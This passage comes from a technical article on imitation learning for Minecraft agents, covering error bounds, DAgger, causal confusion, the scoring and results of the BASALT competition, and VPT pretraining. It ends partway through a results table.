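These figures don't predict how often an agent would fail to build a house. An agent that starts turning a twentieth of a second late has made a mistake by this definition, but no judge would notice. The definition also fits human demonstrations badly. At the half-built wall, 60% of players placed a block and 40% turned. A policy that copied those probabilities perfectly would still choose differently from a given player 48% of the time. The calculation does show that high accuracy on the recordings doesn't guarantee good behaviour over a whole episode.

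### When the agent can recover

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a second bound that takes recovery into account. Suppose the expert could take over after any single wrong action and finish the episode at an extra cost of at most $u$. If $\epsilon$ is now the chance of a mistake in the situations that the *agent* reaches, then

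$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

To see why, imagine that the agent plays the first few steps and the expert plays the rest. Letting the agent play one more step replaces one of the expert's actions with one of the agent's, which adds at most $u$ if the two actions differ and nothing if they match. Going from an episode played by the expert to one played by the agent takes $T$ such replacements, which together add at most $uT\epsilon$.

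A misplaced block might take two seconds, or 40 steps, to remove and replace. With $u = 40$ and one mistake per 10,000 steps, mistakes add at most 58 steps, about three seconds of play. But if the agent presses Escape before the house has a roof, even an expert can't recover, and $u$ can be as large as the rest of the episode. The harm from a given error rate therefore depends on which actions the agent gets wrong.

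### DAgger: asking the expert about the agent's own situations

The second bound needs the agent to make few mistakes in situations it reaches by itself, and ordinary recordings may not cover those. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy play, and store the situations it reaches.
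3. Have the expert label each situation with the action they would have taken.
4. Add these examples to the old ones, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

The expert can also take some of the actions in the early rounds so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with hopeless situations.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, with a person demonstrating the steering. With ordinary cloning, the kart kept falling off the track. More laps of demonstrations didn't help, because the laps were all very similar and showed little about how to recover. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

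In Super Mario Bros., the cloned agent often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a good distance away, so the recordings didn't show what to do when pressed up against one. DAgger's agents got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those situations, and later policies learned to get free. The best of these policies travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. The expert in this experiment was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so labelling took no human time.

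In theory, with enough data in each round, one of DAgger's policies eventually satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected over $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. The cost now grows in proportion to the task's length if $u$ stays small. If no available policy can fit the expert's labels, however, $\epsilon_N$ stays large and more rounds won't fix it. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The loss of a deep neural network doesn't have this shape.

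The number of rounds in the theorem grows roughly with $uT$, which would be impractical for the house. The experiments needed far fewer, but even 20 rounds with one full-length episode each would produce 288,000 images to label. A person who could label the video as it played would need four hours, and the work would be awkward because the video wouldn't respond to their mouse or key presses. If they spent two seconds on each image, they would need 160 hours, nearly twice as long as the contractors spent recording the whole house dataset.

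An agent could ask for help less often. Cohen (2021) studies an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and asks the demonstrator with the leftover probability. If it assigns 55% to placing a block and 35% to turning, it asks 10% of the time. The method also works in environments that never restart, where one mistake can change everything that follows. Cohen proves a limit on how likely the imitator is to cause an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control. For the village, such an event might be a villager's death.

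### Does a longer task have to be harder?

More recent theory suggests that the $T^2$ bound is often too pessimistic. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that behavioural cloning with the log loss, introduced in the previous section, can avoid any harm from a longer horizon, as discussed in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025).

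The log loss is useful here because it adds up over an episode. The probability a policy assigns to a player's whole sequence of actions is the product of its probabilities at each step. If the policy assigns a probability of 0.9999 to every action in an average house recording of 7,820 steps, it assigns the whole sequence a probability of 0.46. The total loss is minus the logarithm of 0.46, or 0.78. Minimising this loss therefore brings both the agent's individual actions and its whole episodes closer to the players'.

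The earlier calculation assumed one error in 10,000 steps for a task of any length, but longer recordings also contain more examples to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as recordings get longer. If it falls in proportion to the length, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the episode stays the same. This requires the same rule to apply throughout the task, a network that can represent that rule, and enough recordings to learn it. The total penalty for an episode must also have a fixed maximum, since otherwise the agent could lose more in a longer episode.

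The argument fails when actions are continuous. If a player can turn by any angle, the agent will almost never choose exactly the same angle as the expert, so it makes a tiny mistake at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner with $n$ examples of a simple continuous rule can get within about $1/n$ of the right answer and still almost never match it exactly, which makes any guarantee that relies on exact matches useless.

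They go on to prove that tiny errors can grow exponentially, even in systems where the effect of a disturbance normally fades by itself. They construct a family of control tasks with $H$ steps in which the extra cost in the worst case is at least

$$C \min\{1.05^H \epsilon_n,\; c\}.$$

Here $\epsilon_n$ is, up to a constant, an error that some learner can achieve on the expert's states from $n$ demonstrations. $C$ is a constant, and $c$ is a cap that depends on how sharply the learner's policy can change between states. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200, so the cost reaches the cap quickly.

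The proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart from the recordings. The expert's corrections steady one system but would make the other swing further and further. Doing nothing would keep both steady, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Any rule that does imitate the expert will destabilise one of the systems.

This result covers every algorithm that learns only from recordings and produces a simple policy, including offline inverse reinforcement learning. A simple policy has no memory, changes smoothly with the state, and adds the same random variation everywhere. The proof's construction fails if the policy drops any one of these restrictions. In their simulations, agents did better when they carried out four or eight actions in a row before looking again, which is called *action chunking*. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help, which fits the racing result, where the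 laps were too similar. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in systems where disturbances naturally grow, no method can always avoid exponential error using recordings alone.

### Which assumptions hold in Minecraft?

The house task doesn't fit any of these theorems exactly.

| Assumption | Where it matters | Does the house task meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The expert can cheaply correct any mistake | The $uT\epsilon$ bound | For a misplaced block, but not for pressing Escape too early |
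| Actions come from a finite list | The log-loss result | Yes for keys; for the mouse only if the designer divides its movement into ranges |
| The policy can represent the expert's rule | The log-loss result | Doubtful, since players remember things that are no longer on screen |
| An episode has a fixed maximum cost | The log-loss result | Yes, if the cost is a single verdict from a judge |
| The world responds smoothly to actions | The exponential lower bound | No, because blocks snap to a grid |
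| The expert always acts the same way in the same state | The exponential lower bound | No, players differ |

An agent that chooses from a list of mouse movements is closest to the setting of the log-loss result. This is encouraging, but dividing the mouse's movement into ranges introduces rounding errors. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that these can also compound exponentially, though their proof doesn't establish this for Minecraft. Minecraft's grid makes many small aiming errors harmless, since a block lands in the same square wherever the player clicks on a given face. But an error that crosses the edge of that face puts the block somewhere else.

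### Copying the previous action

An agent can also learn the wrong rule from recordings that contain no mistakes. Collecting a log takes 60 steps of hitting in a row, and on 59 of them the player's previous action was also hitting. The rule "repeat the last action" therefore predicts nearly every step correctly. An agent that follows it will never collect a log, because it starts the episode with no buttons pressed and keeps repeating that.

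De Haan and colleagues called this problem *causal confusion* in 2019. The agent relies on something that accompanies the right action (here, its own previous action) instead of the reason for that action (the tree in front of it). Both predict the player's behaviour well in the recordings, so the agent has little reason to prefer one to the other. Once the agent is in control, the two can predict different actions.

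Hiding the previous action from the agent may not be enough, because the image can reveal it. In Minecraft, cracks spread across a block while a player is hitting it. A policy that hits only when it sees cracks would do well on the recordings but would never start breaking a block.

Ross and colleagues' handwriting experiment shows a milder effect of relying on earlier outputs. Their program read words one letter at a time and recognised 82% of letters when it looked at each one separately. Training it with the correct previous letter as an extra input raised this to 83.6%, although in use that input was the program's own previous prediction, which could be wrong. DAgger trained the program on its own predictions and raised the figure to 85.5%. In Minecraft, DAgger could similarly correct the agent that stands idle in front of a tree, because the expert would label that image "hit".

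### Missing memory

More recordings can't make up for an agent's lack of memory. For example, during the closing tour of the house, an agent without memory can't tell its first view of the front wall from its last.

Suppose each view lasts one step. In the recordings, players responded to this image by turning half the time and pressing Escape the other half. If the agent learns those probabilities perfectly, it ends the tour before it starts in 50% of episodes, finishes correctly in 25%, and begins a second circle in the other 25%. DAgger wouldn't solve this, because the expert would label the same image differently at different times.

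Memory would let the agent tell the two views apart, but it would also give the agent more evidence of its own recent actions, which could make causal confusion worse. A designer who adds memory needs to test the agent by letting it play, because causal confusion may also raise its accuracy on recordings.

### One Escape in 7,820 steps

In an average house demonstration, the player presses Escape on only one of about 7,820 steps. A policy that predicts every other step perfectly but never presses Escape makes 1.3 errors per 10,000 steps. That is close to the error rate in the earlier calculation, yet the policy never finishes the task.

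The agent can just as easily end the episode too early. If it can't recognise a finished house and gives Escape its average probability, 1 in 7,820, at every step, it will end 39% of episodes before half the average building time has passed.

Training gives the agent only a weak incentive to fix this. With that constant probability, Escape adds about 10 to the loss for each recording, roughly 9 from the step where the player pressed it and 1 from all the other steps combined. Learning to recognise the right moment could reduce the loss by at most 10. Improving the prediction of ordinary movement by just 0.01 per step would reduce it by 78. A network with limited capacity may therefore get better at walking while it still can't tell when the house is finished.

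A designer could count each Escape step 100 times, but this would also change the probabilities the agent learns. An agent that still couldn't recognise the end of the task would press Escape after about four seconds on average. Milani and colleagues' baseline code makes a milder change by removing the steps where the player did nothing. Every other action then makes up a larger share of the data, although Escape remains very rare.

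The same difficulty affects other brief actions that decide whether an attempt succeeds, such as pouring the water for a waterfall or closing the gate of an animal pen. Errors in these actions barely change average accuracy, so a designer has to check the actions separately.

### Learning from the agent's own alternatives

A more recent method lets the agent see the results of actions that the expert didn't take, without a reward or further help from the expert. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on language agents, which are language models that carry out tasks such as shopping on a website or planning a trip.

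At each step of a demonstration, the agent proposes several alternatives to the expert's action. It tries them and records what happens next. Zhang and colleagues use these results in two ways:

- **Implicit world modelling.** The model first learns to predict the result of each action, then trains on the expert's actions as usual. If it enters an invalid date on a booking site, for example, it learns to expect an error message.
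- **Self-reflection.** The model compares the results and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then trains to produce both the explanation and the expert's action.

They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. Both methods beat ordinary imitation in every case, but the gains varied widely. These are some of the success rates:

| Benchmark and model size | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
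|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping), 3 billion | 41.8% | 60.2% | 52.7% |
| TravelPlanner (trip planning), 8 billion | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text), 8 billion | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (website tasks), 8 billion | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The methods also helped in unfamiliar versions of the tasks. In the unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.3% with imitation, 78.1% with world modelling and 72.7% with self-reflection. On WebShop, the methods needed only an eighth of the demonstrations to beat ordinary imitation trained on all of them.

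The model's WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0% when it trained on explanations of the expert's actions without the observed results of the alternatives, so those results seem to matter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the explanations contained invented facts.

Early experience gives the agent less information about recovering from mistakes than DAgger does, because the agent sees what happens after a wrong action but no expert labels the resulting situation with the correct next action. Early experience also requires an environment where the agent can try several actions from the same point in a demonstration.

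It is unclear whether this would work in Minecraft, because these agents received text and BASALT's agents receive images. A click on a website often loads a new page, whereas a step in Minecraft lasts a twentieth of a second and usually changes the picture very little. An agent building a house would probably need to try longer sequences of actions before it could learn much from the results.

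## How well did agents do in the BASALT competitions?

People beat every agent on all four tasks in 2022, the only year the leaderboard included human players. In both years, the winning team wrote much of its agent's behaviour by hand instead of having the agent learn it from demonstrations. How informative these results are depends on how the judges compared the agents.

### From two videos to a score

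A judge watched two videos of different agents attempting the same task from the same starting point in the same Minecraft world, then picked the better attempt or called it a draw. In 2021 the judges were contractors. In 2022 they were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, who had to pass a quiz on Minecraft and then justify each choice in at least 100 characters. The organisers used these explanations to find careless judges and removed 417 answers.

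To turn the choices into ratings, the organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system for games. TrueSkill gives each agent an estimated skill $m$ and an uncertainty $s$. If a judge prefers agent A to agent B, A's estimate goes up and B's goes down. The change is larger if the result was surprising or if the system knows little about the agents so far. Leaving draws aside, the chance that A beats B is

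$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\beta$ measures how much an agent's performance varies between attempts. In 2022 the organisers also used the uncertainties to decide which videos to show next, choosing pairs whose comparison would teach them the most.

An agent can be good at finding caves and hopeless at building houses, so each agent had a separate rating for each task. To combine them, the organisers converted each rating $x$ to

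$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task. An agent's overall score is the average of its four converted ratings. Dividing by $\sigma$ prevents one task from dominating the total. But if all the agents perform about equally badly, $\sigma$ is tiny, and dividing by it would turn meaningless differences into large ones. The organisers therefore never divided by less than 1.

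The 2021 scores for the house task are too close together to rank the agents. The converted scores ran from −0.12 to 0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Dividing by $\sigma$ would have made the standard deviation 1, so under this rule the organisers must have divided by 1, and the scores are differences in TrueSkill points. Shah and colleagues report that the uncertainty in a single agent's rating was typically about 0.7 points, more than twice the gap between the top and bottom agents. With TrueSkill's default $\beta$ of about 4.2, the top agent would win only 52% of its decided comparisons with the bottom one.

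### A scale that depends on the field

The scores also depend on who else takes part. Suppose four agents have ratings of 22, 24, 26 and 28. The best agent gets a converted score of 1.16. If two people with ratings of 40 join the leaderboard, the mean rises to 30 and the standard deviation to 8. The same agent's score then drops to −0.25, although its houses are no worse.

The 2022 leaderboard included two people and an agent that pressed random keys, so the winners' averages of 0.67 in 2021 and 0.73 in 2022 don't show whether agents improved.

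Frequent draws are another weakness. In 2021, judges called a draw in 80% of comparisons. In 2022, the share was 27.8% for caves, 30.8% for waterfalls, 43.8% for houses and 44.2% for animal pens. In their report on the 2022 competition, Milani and colleagues caution that the drop may be due to the change of judges. The wider field may also have reduced draws, since a person's attempt is easy to tell from a random agent's.

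TrueSkill treats a draw as evidence that two agents are similar in ability, but a draw doesn't show whether both built a good house or both wandered around the village until time ran out. For the house task in 2022, judges made 731 comparisons, of which 411 had a winner. The 17 agents form 136 possible pairs, so there were only about three comparisons with a winner per pair on average. That is enough to distinguish people from agents, but not to rank agents of similar ability.

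### How do you tune an agent without a score?

During the competition, teams couldn't easily tell whether a change to their agent had helped. The public leaderboard in 2021 had too few human judgements to be reliable, and the final ranking was completely different. Shah and colleagues suspect that this discouraged people. BASALT received 271 submissions that year, compared with about 1,190 for MineRL Diamond, which had a fixed reward function.

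In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) studied how developers could choose an agent's settings, such as network size, without a reward. They used nine simulated robot tasks and three imitation methods: behavioural cloning, a method based on GAIL, and a method that rewards the agent for staying close to the recorded states and actions. For each method and task, they tried 100 combinations of settings five times each, training 13,500 agents in total.

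They then simulated developers who each had 25 combinations to choose from and couldn't see the true reward. These developers could choose by several substitute measures, including:

- **Action error.** How much do the agent's actions differ from the expert's in the recorded situations? This requires no play by the agent.
- **State divergence.** How much do the situations the agent reaches differ from those in the recordings? The researchers measured this as the smallest average distance by which they would have to move one set of situations to turn it into the other.
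- **Learned reward.** How much reward does the agent earn from the reward function that the imitation method itself produced?

State divergence worked best for all three methods. Developers who used it to choose both the method and its settings got agents that performed about as well as the expert on average. Action error was less reliable because it doesn't measure where the agent's actions lead. The learned reward was usually worse still. In the GAIL-based method, the discriminator keeps changing during training, so a reward of 100 in one run may not mean the same as a reward of 100 in another.

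Choosing agents by the true reward made the methods look better than they would be in practice. On the four tasks with a robot hand, agents chosen by the true reward did much better than agents chosen by any of the substitutes. Some even did better than the expert they were imitating, which Hussenot and colleagues consider a side effect of the selection. These results support Shah's suspicion that access to a hidden score makes imitation methods look too good.

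Developers could instead tune an agent on a similar task that does have a reward, then use the same settings on the real task. This worked much better for cloning than for the GAIL-based method. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the GAIL-based method tuned on the hopping robot scored 1.19 on that task but only 0.08 at opening a door. When tuned on the door task itself, it scored 1.04 on that task. Cloning tuned on the hopping robot scored 1.01 on the door task.

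A BASALT team could have tuned its agent on the diamond shovel task, which has a reward, but making a shovel is not much like building a house. State divergence is also harder to use in Minecraft, because it requires calculating the distance between situations, which is simple with the positions of a robot's joints but not with images. Hussenot and colleagues suggest first using a network to summarise each image as a list of numbers, though they didn't test this. Even with a good distance, an agent that builds an oak house in a sandstone village may see images much like those in the recordings, so a low divergence could be evidence that the agent builds houses but not that they suit the village.

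### 2021: three methods, one close result

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks in 2021. The organisers supplied a baseline that used behavioural cloning.

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
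| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

**KAIROS** was a team from the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich et al., 2022) reports that the team first tried to learn whole tasks. Behavioural cloning did badly with the 40 to 80 demonstrations available for each task that year. The team also tried GAIL but found it impractical with image observations and the competition's four-day training limit. They therefore divided each task into smaller parts and used learning for only some of them.

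One learned part was a policy for walking around, which the team trained on the recordings after deleting every action except movement. They also trained an image classifier to recognise 12 situations, such as being inside a cave, having a good view of a waterfall, or facing a flat area of about six by six blocks. People labelled 81,888 images from the recordings to train it. More than half of the labels were "none", and only 1.3% were "inside cave", so the team sampled the rarer situations more often during training.

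The remaining parts were scripts, fixed sequences of actions written by a person. A hand-written program decided which part controlled the agent at each step. In the cave task, for example, the learned policy walked until the classifier was confident that the agent was inside a cave, and then a script threw the snowball that ended the episode. This avoids having to learn the throw, which occurs only once in each recording. The classifier can instead learn from every image taken inside a cave.

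Some scripts needed the agent's position, but the rules did not allow them to read it from the game. KAIROS estimated the position from the agent's own key presses. A player walks about 0.216 metres per step, so the program added that distance in the direction the agent was facing. Before building the pen, the agent used the resulting map to return to animals it had seen. However, the program couldn't reliably detect when the agent was stuck, so if the agent walked into a tree for five seconds, its estimated position would be wrong by more than 21 metres.

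**obsidian** used IQ-Learn for all four tasks, with no extra labels and few changes between tasks. The agent's network had memory, which helped with behaviour that lasts many steps, such as swimming. In the waterfall task, the agent learned to stay near the waterfall it had made and end the episode, while agents without memory tended to walk away. Shah and colleagues say this often determined whether an agent succeeded.

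The agent still tended to stop too early, so the team let it end an episode only when the probability it assigned to stopping passed a threshold. Without the threshold, even a tiny probability at every step would eventually make the agent stop by chance. If the threshold is too high, though, the agent never stops.

**NotYourRL** trained a network to estimate Q-values from the demonstrations. The team also trained a reward model but left it out of the final entry because it brought no visible improvement. They made the task easier to learn by shortening the list of actions, for instance by removing sneaking and sprinting and limiting camera movements to a few fixed sizes.

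KAIROS won because of its large lead on the waterfall task. Its average over the other three tasks is −0.05, compared with 0.74 for obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL. The result also depended on the rule against dividing by less than 1. If you rescale the published scores so that every task has a standard deviation of 1, obsidian comes first and KAIROS fourth. That ranking is less trustworthy than the official one, because it gives the near-random differences on the house task as much weight as KAIROS's lead on waterfalls. But Shah and colleagues say that another round of judging could have changed the order of the top three.

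These three teams were much more clearly ahead of the others, but their agents were still not good at the tasks. Even in the cave task, which the organisers had meant to be easy, the best agents succeeded far less often than people do.

### 2022: a scripted builder pulls ahead

The number of teams rose from 37 to 63 in 2022. Teams could now start from VPT, a model that could already move around a Minecraft world. The new baseline was a VPT model that the organisers had trained further on each task's demonstrations.

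*Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (Ishida, 2024) describes how this baseline failed. In the cave task it explored fairly well but started digging when it got stuck, although the rules forbade digging to find a cave. In the waterfall task it emptied its bucket in arbitrary places and walked on. In the village it ran around and occasionally dropped a block or fence. Ishida attributes much of this to the model's short memory. It received only the last 128 images, or 6.4 seconds, so if it started a house and then walked for longer than that, it had no record of having started.

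| Task | Human 2 | Human 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | voggite | Baseline | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
| Waterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| Animal pen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
| House | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

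(The text of the competition report gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, but its four task scores average 0.73, as the table says.)

**GoUp**, a team from the Chinese games company NetEase, noticed that every task involves walking around, finding a suitable target, and then doing something there. For walking, they used a VPT model that they had trained further on the cave recordings. To find targets, they trained image detectors to recognise caves, animals, mountain tops and flat ground, using about 26,000 hand-labelled images from the demonstrations.

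When the flat-ground detector found a promising site, a script checked the site further by making the agent take some test actions and looking at how the image changed. The script could also dig or place blocks to level the ground. If the site still wasn't flat, the agent tried somewhere else.

The team wrote separate scripts by hand to build the house's pillars, walls and doors. The agent used the screen image to work out which stage it had reached and ran the matching script. The scripts only worked if the agent faced exactly the right direction, so the program looked for straight lines in the image and used them to correct the agent's angle.

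**UniTeam** searched the recorded demonstrations instead of training a new policy. It used VPT to turn the agent's recent images into a list of numbers, found the moment in the demonstrations with the most similar list, and copied what the player did next. At every step it compared the agent's situation with the demonstration, and it searched again when the two differed too much, or after 128 steps at the latest.

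Following one recording at a time avoids averaging between players and lets the agent carry out a consistent series of actions instead of deciding afresh at every step. But if the agent stands one block further from the wall than the player did, the copied actions put the next block in the wrong place. That would explain why UniTeam had the best cave score of any team but did little better than average on the house, though nobody tested this.

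Ishida's entry, **voggite**, improved the cloning baseline. It ran the recordings through VPT once and stored the output, so only a small network needed training. It gave rare actions more weight during training. To deal with the agent's short memory, it treated the first "use" action, such as pouring the water or placing a block, as the start of a new stage. After pouring the water, the agent turned round, moved for five seconds and ended the episode. In the new stage of the two village tasks, it was less likely to walk and more likely to place blocks.

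Voggite beat the baseline by 0.66 on waterfalls and by 0.64 on caves. It had no hand-written change of stage on caves, so the other changes to training probably accounted for the gain there. The change of stage didn't help on the animal pen, where voggite and the baseline scored almost the same.

On the house task, GoUp scored about halfway between the next-best team and the two people. Most of the other top teams scored within a few tenths of the baseline. GoUp's lead was much smaller on the animal pen, where it scored 0.28 and the people about 2.5. The pen requires similar construction, but the agent also has to lead moving animals into it, and a fixed sequence of actions is less suited to that.

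The organisers had hoped that teams would fine-tune their agents with human feedback. The teams KAIROS and KABasalt, which worked on learning from people's comparisons, both scored slightly below the baseline. They still won research prizes, which the organisers gave for promising ideas even if the agents did badly. Their low scores in one competition are weak evidence against the approach, since KABasalt spent much of its effort getting the software to work with VPT.

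### What did the judges see besides the winner?

After the competition, the organisers released the demonstrations and the judges' answers as the BEDD dataset. It contains 13,928 videos (361 hours) of people doing the tasks and the judges' 3,049 comparisons from 2022. The recording software split long episodes into five-minute files, so the 1,399 house videos come from only 778 episodes.

The 2022 competition report gives a figure of more than 600 hours of demonstrations, which Ishida repeats. None of the sources explains why this differs from the lower figure, which matches the dataset's 26 million image-action pairs (361 hours at 20 steps a second).

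For each pair of videos, judges chose the better player and answered several other questions. For the house task, they said whether each player had harmed the village and compared the players on seven points, including the house's location, how well it matched the village's style, and which player seemed more human. The dataset has 27,905 answers in total, including the choices of better player.

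Milani and colleagues' BEDD paper compares the two people with GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline and the random agent. None of the learned agents did better than the people on any question, including those on style and harm to the village. An agent that does nothing also does no harm, so the answers on harm are informative only alongside those on whether the player built a house.

The separate answers are most useful when an agent does only part of a task well. GoUp's agent created waterfalls nearly as often as the people did, but judges gave it much lower marks for the location and the final picture. In the cave task, the agent was reasonably good at reaching areas likely to have caves, but often failed to find one. Milani and colleagues suggest that its cave detector limited its performance.

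The overall choice is a weaker measure of style. One judge said the player on the right was better because it had built a house, although it had used the wrong type of block. When most agents can't build a house at all, any house is likely to win, whatever it looks like. The 2022 house ratings therefore mainly measure whether an agent could build a house, and are a poor measure of whether it had learned to match a village's style.

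Milani and colleagues point out that the question about human-likeness doesn't specify whether the comparison is with a beginner or an expert. Seeming human also isn't evidence that an agent learned from people. In 2021 the organisers judged the most human-like agent in a separate round, and KAIROS won that too, with a combination of learned walking and hand-written scripts.

### Could hand-written rules have been enough?

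When Shah announced BASALT in 2021, some readers objected that the rules were too loose because they allowed heuristics, which are hand-written rules for what to do in particular situations. One critic could imagine solving the waterfall task without any machine learning, with an enormous amount of work. If that was possible, a team could win with methods that would be useless on harder tasks. The critic thought it would be more interesting if teams didn't know the task in advance, so that the agent had to learn it from demonstrations or a description.

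Shah answered that designers in the real world do know what task they want done, and he didn't want to ban methods they could use in practice. The organisers had also considered how someone might solve each proposed task with heuristics, and had dropped a couple of tasks as a result. He admitted that the remaining tasks might still be too simple, but predicted that solving them with heuristics would take longer than building a system that learned from demonstrations.

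The results support parts of both positions. Both winning teams relied heavily on scripts, and only the agent with scripted building clearly stood out on the house task. GoUp developed it during a four-month competition. No team produced a comparable house by learning from demonstrations in that time, so the claim that learning would be quicker did not hold in 2022. The comparison is rough because nobody reported how many hours each team worked.

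Shah was right that heuristics wouldn't solve the tasks, if solving them means performing as well as a person. GoUp scored 1.11 on the house, well below the 2.28 and 2.34 that people scored. Its agent was also only partly hand-written, since it walked using a learned policy and found a site using trained detectors. The team wrote scripts for procedures they could describe exactly, such as putting up a wall, and used learning for tasks they couldn't, such as recognising a cave. None of the leading entries tested the critic's stronger claim that someone could do without machine learning altogether.

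The worry about harder tasks also looks justified. To build a bridge instead of a house, GoUp would have to write new construction scripts, while obsidian could keep its method and train on recordings of people building bridges, with some adjustments to the list of actions and the network. In 2021, obsidian's more general method put it at little disadvantage on the overall leaderboard, but it didn't produce a good house.

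None of the top three entries in either year trained its final agent on a hand-written reward, though the rules allowed it. GoUp's success with scripts doesn't show that a reward function for building the house is easy to write.

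## What has pretraining on large amounts of gameplay changed?

Agents pretrained on thousands of hours of gameplay can now find caves almost as often as people do and sometimes make a waterfall, but they still can't build the village house. In the latest test on BASALT's tasks, every agent that learned to build from data scored zero on the house task, while GoUp's scripted builder from 2022 succeeded in 91% of attempts.

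*Pretraining* means training a network on a large, general dataset before training it on the task itself. The house dataset has only 85 hours of play, and an agent without pretraining must use it to learn how to walk, swim and open a menu as well as how to build. VPT, the OpenAI model that many 2022 teams started from, had already learned much of this from online videos.

### How VPT learned from videos without actions

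Behavioural cloning needs to know which keys the player pressed at each image, and online videos of Minecraft don't include this. Baker and colleagues filled in the missing actions in four steps:

1. They paid contractors to play and recorded the screen, keys and mouse, which gave them 1,962 hours of labelled play.
2. They trained an *inverse dynamics model* on these recordings. This network takes a stretch of video and infers which action the player took at each step.
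3. They searched the web for Minecraft videos, found about 270,000 hours, and filtered out unsuitable parts, such as those with the player's face over the game. The inverse dynamics model then labelled the remaining 70,000 hours or so.
4. They trained a policy with half a billion parameters on these labels by ordinary behavioural cloning.

The inverse dynamics model has an easier job than the policy because it also receives the images that come afterwards. For a video of $T$ images, the two networks predict

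$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Policy:} \quad & \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t), \\
\text{Inverse dynamics model:} \quad & p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, \dots, o_T).
\end{aligned}
$$

At the half-built wall, 60% of players placed a block and 40% turned, so a policy can at best predict those odds. The next few images show which action a player took, because either a block appears in the gap or the view swings to the right.

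On recordings held back from training, the inverse dynamics model predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly. It needed about a hundredth of the data that a cloned policy did. Baker and colleagues later found little benefit beyond 100 hours of labelled play, so this expensive part of the dataset could have been much smaller.

### What came from cloning and what came from rewards

The cloned model could chop trees, make planks, swim, hunt animals and climb by stacking blocks under itself. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables on average in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

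Baker and colleagues then trained the pretrained model further on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house from scratch, mostly out of wood, sand and dirt. The agent then crafted 59 times as many items as before and made its first wooden and stone tools. The evaluation counted the items the agent collected and crafted, which doesn't show whether it built a house. The agent also raided villages more often than before, which BASALT's judges would probably have counted as harm.

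Baker and colleagues used rewards to train an agent to get diamonds. They gave it points for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe and let it play about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or more than 200,000 hours. They started from a model trained to imitate the first few minutes of human games, the version that had avoided the crafting-table loophole.

| Item | Agent after cloning and rewards | People with the same goal |
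|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% of episodes | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

An agent that began with random weights never learned to collect logs reliably from rewards alone. The pretrained agent stalled after 100,000 episodes when Baker and colleagues removed a penalty for moving too far from its original policy. They think the agent forgot skills it had learned from people, such as making a pickaxe, before those skills could earn rewards.

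### Agents that follow instructions

VPT receives only images, so a user can't tell it to build a house. STEVE-1 (2023) is a version of VPT trained further to follow short text instructions. JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA, both from 2025, start from a model that already handles language and images and train it to output key presses and mouse movements. The result is called a *vision-language-action model*. All three learn to act from recorded play, without a reward for completing the task.

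More recent systems add rewards after imitation. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *GROW*, first cloned about three million recorded steps, then ran reinforcement learning on eight tasks, such as mining a birch log, crafting a furnace and killing a skeleton. A program gave the agent 1 for success and 0 for failure. They tested it on more than 800 tasks:

| Agent | Finding and mining blocks | Crafting and smelting | Combat |
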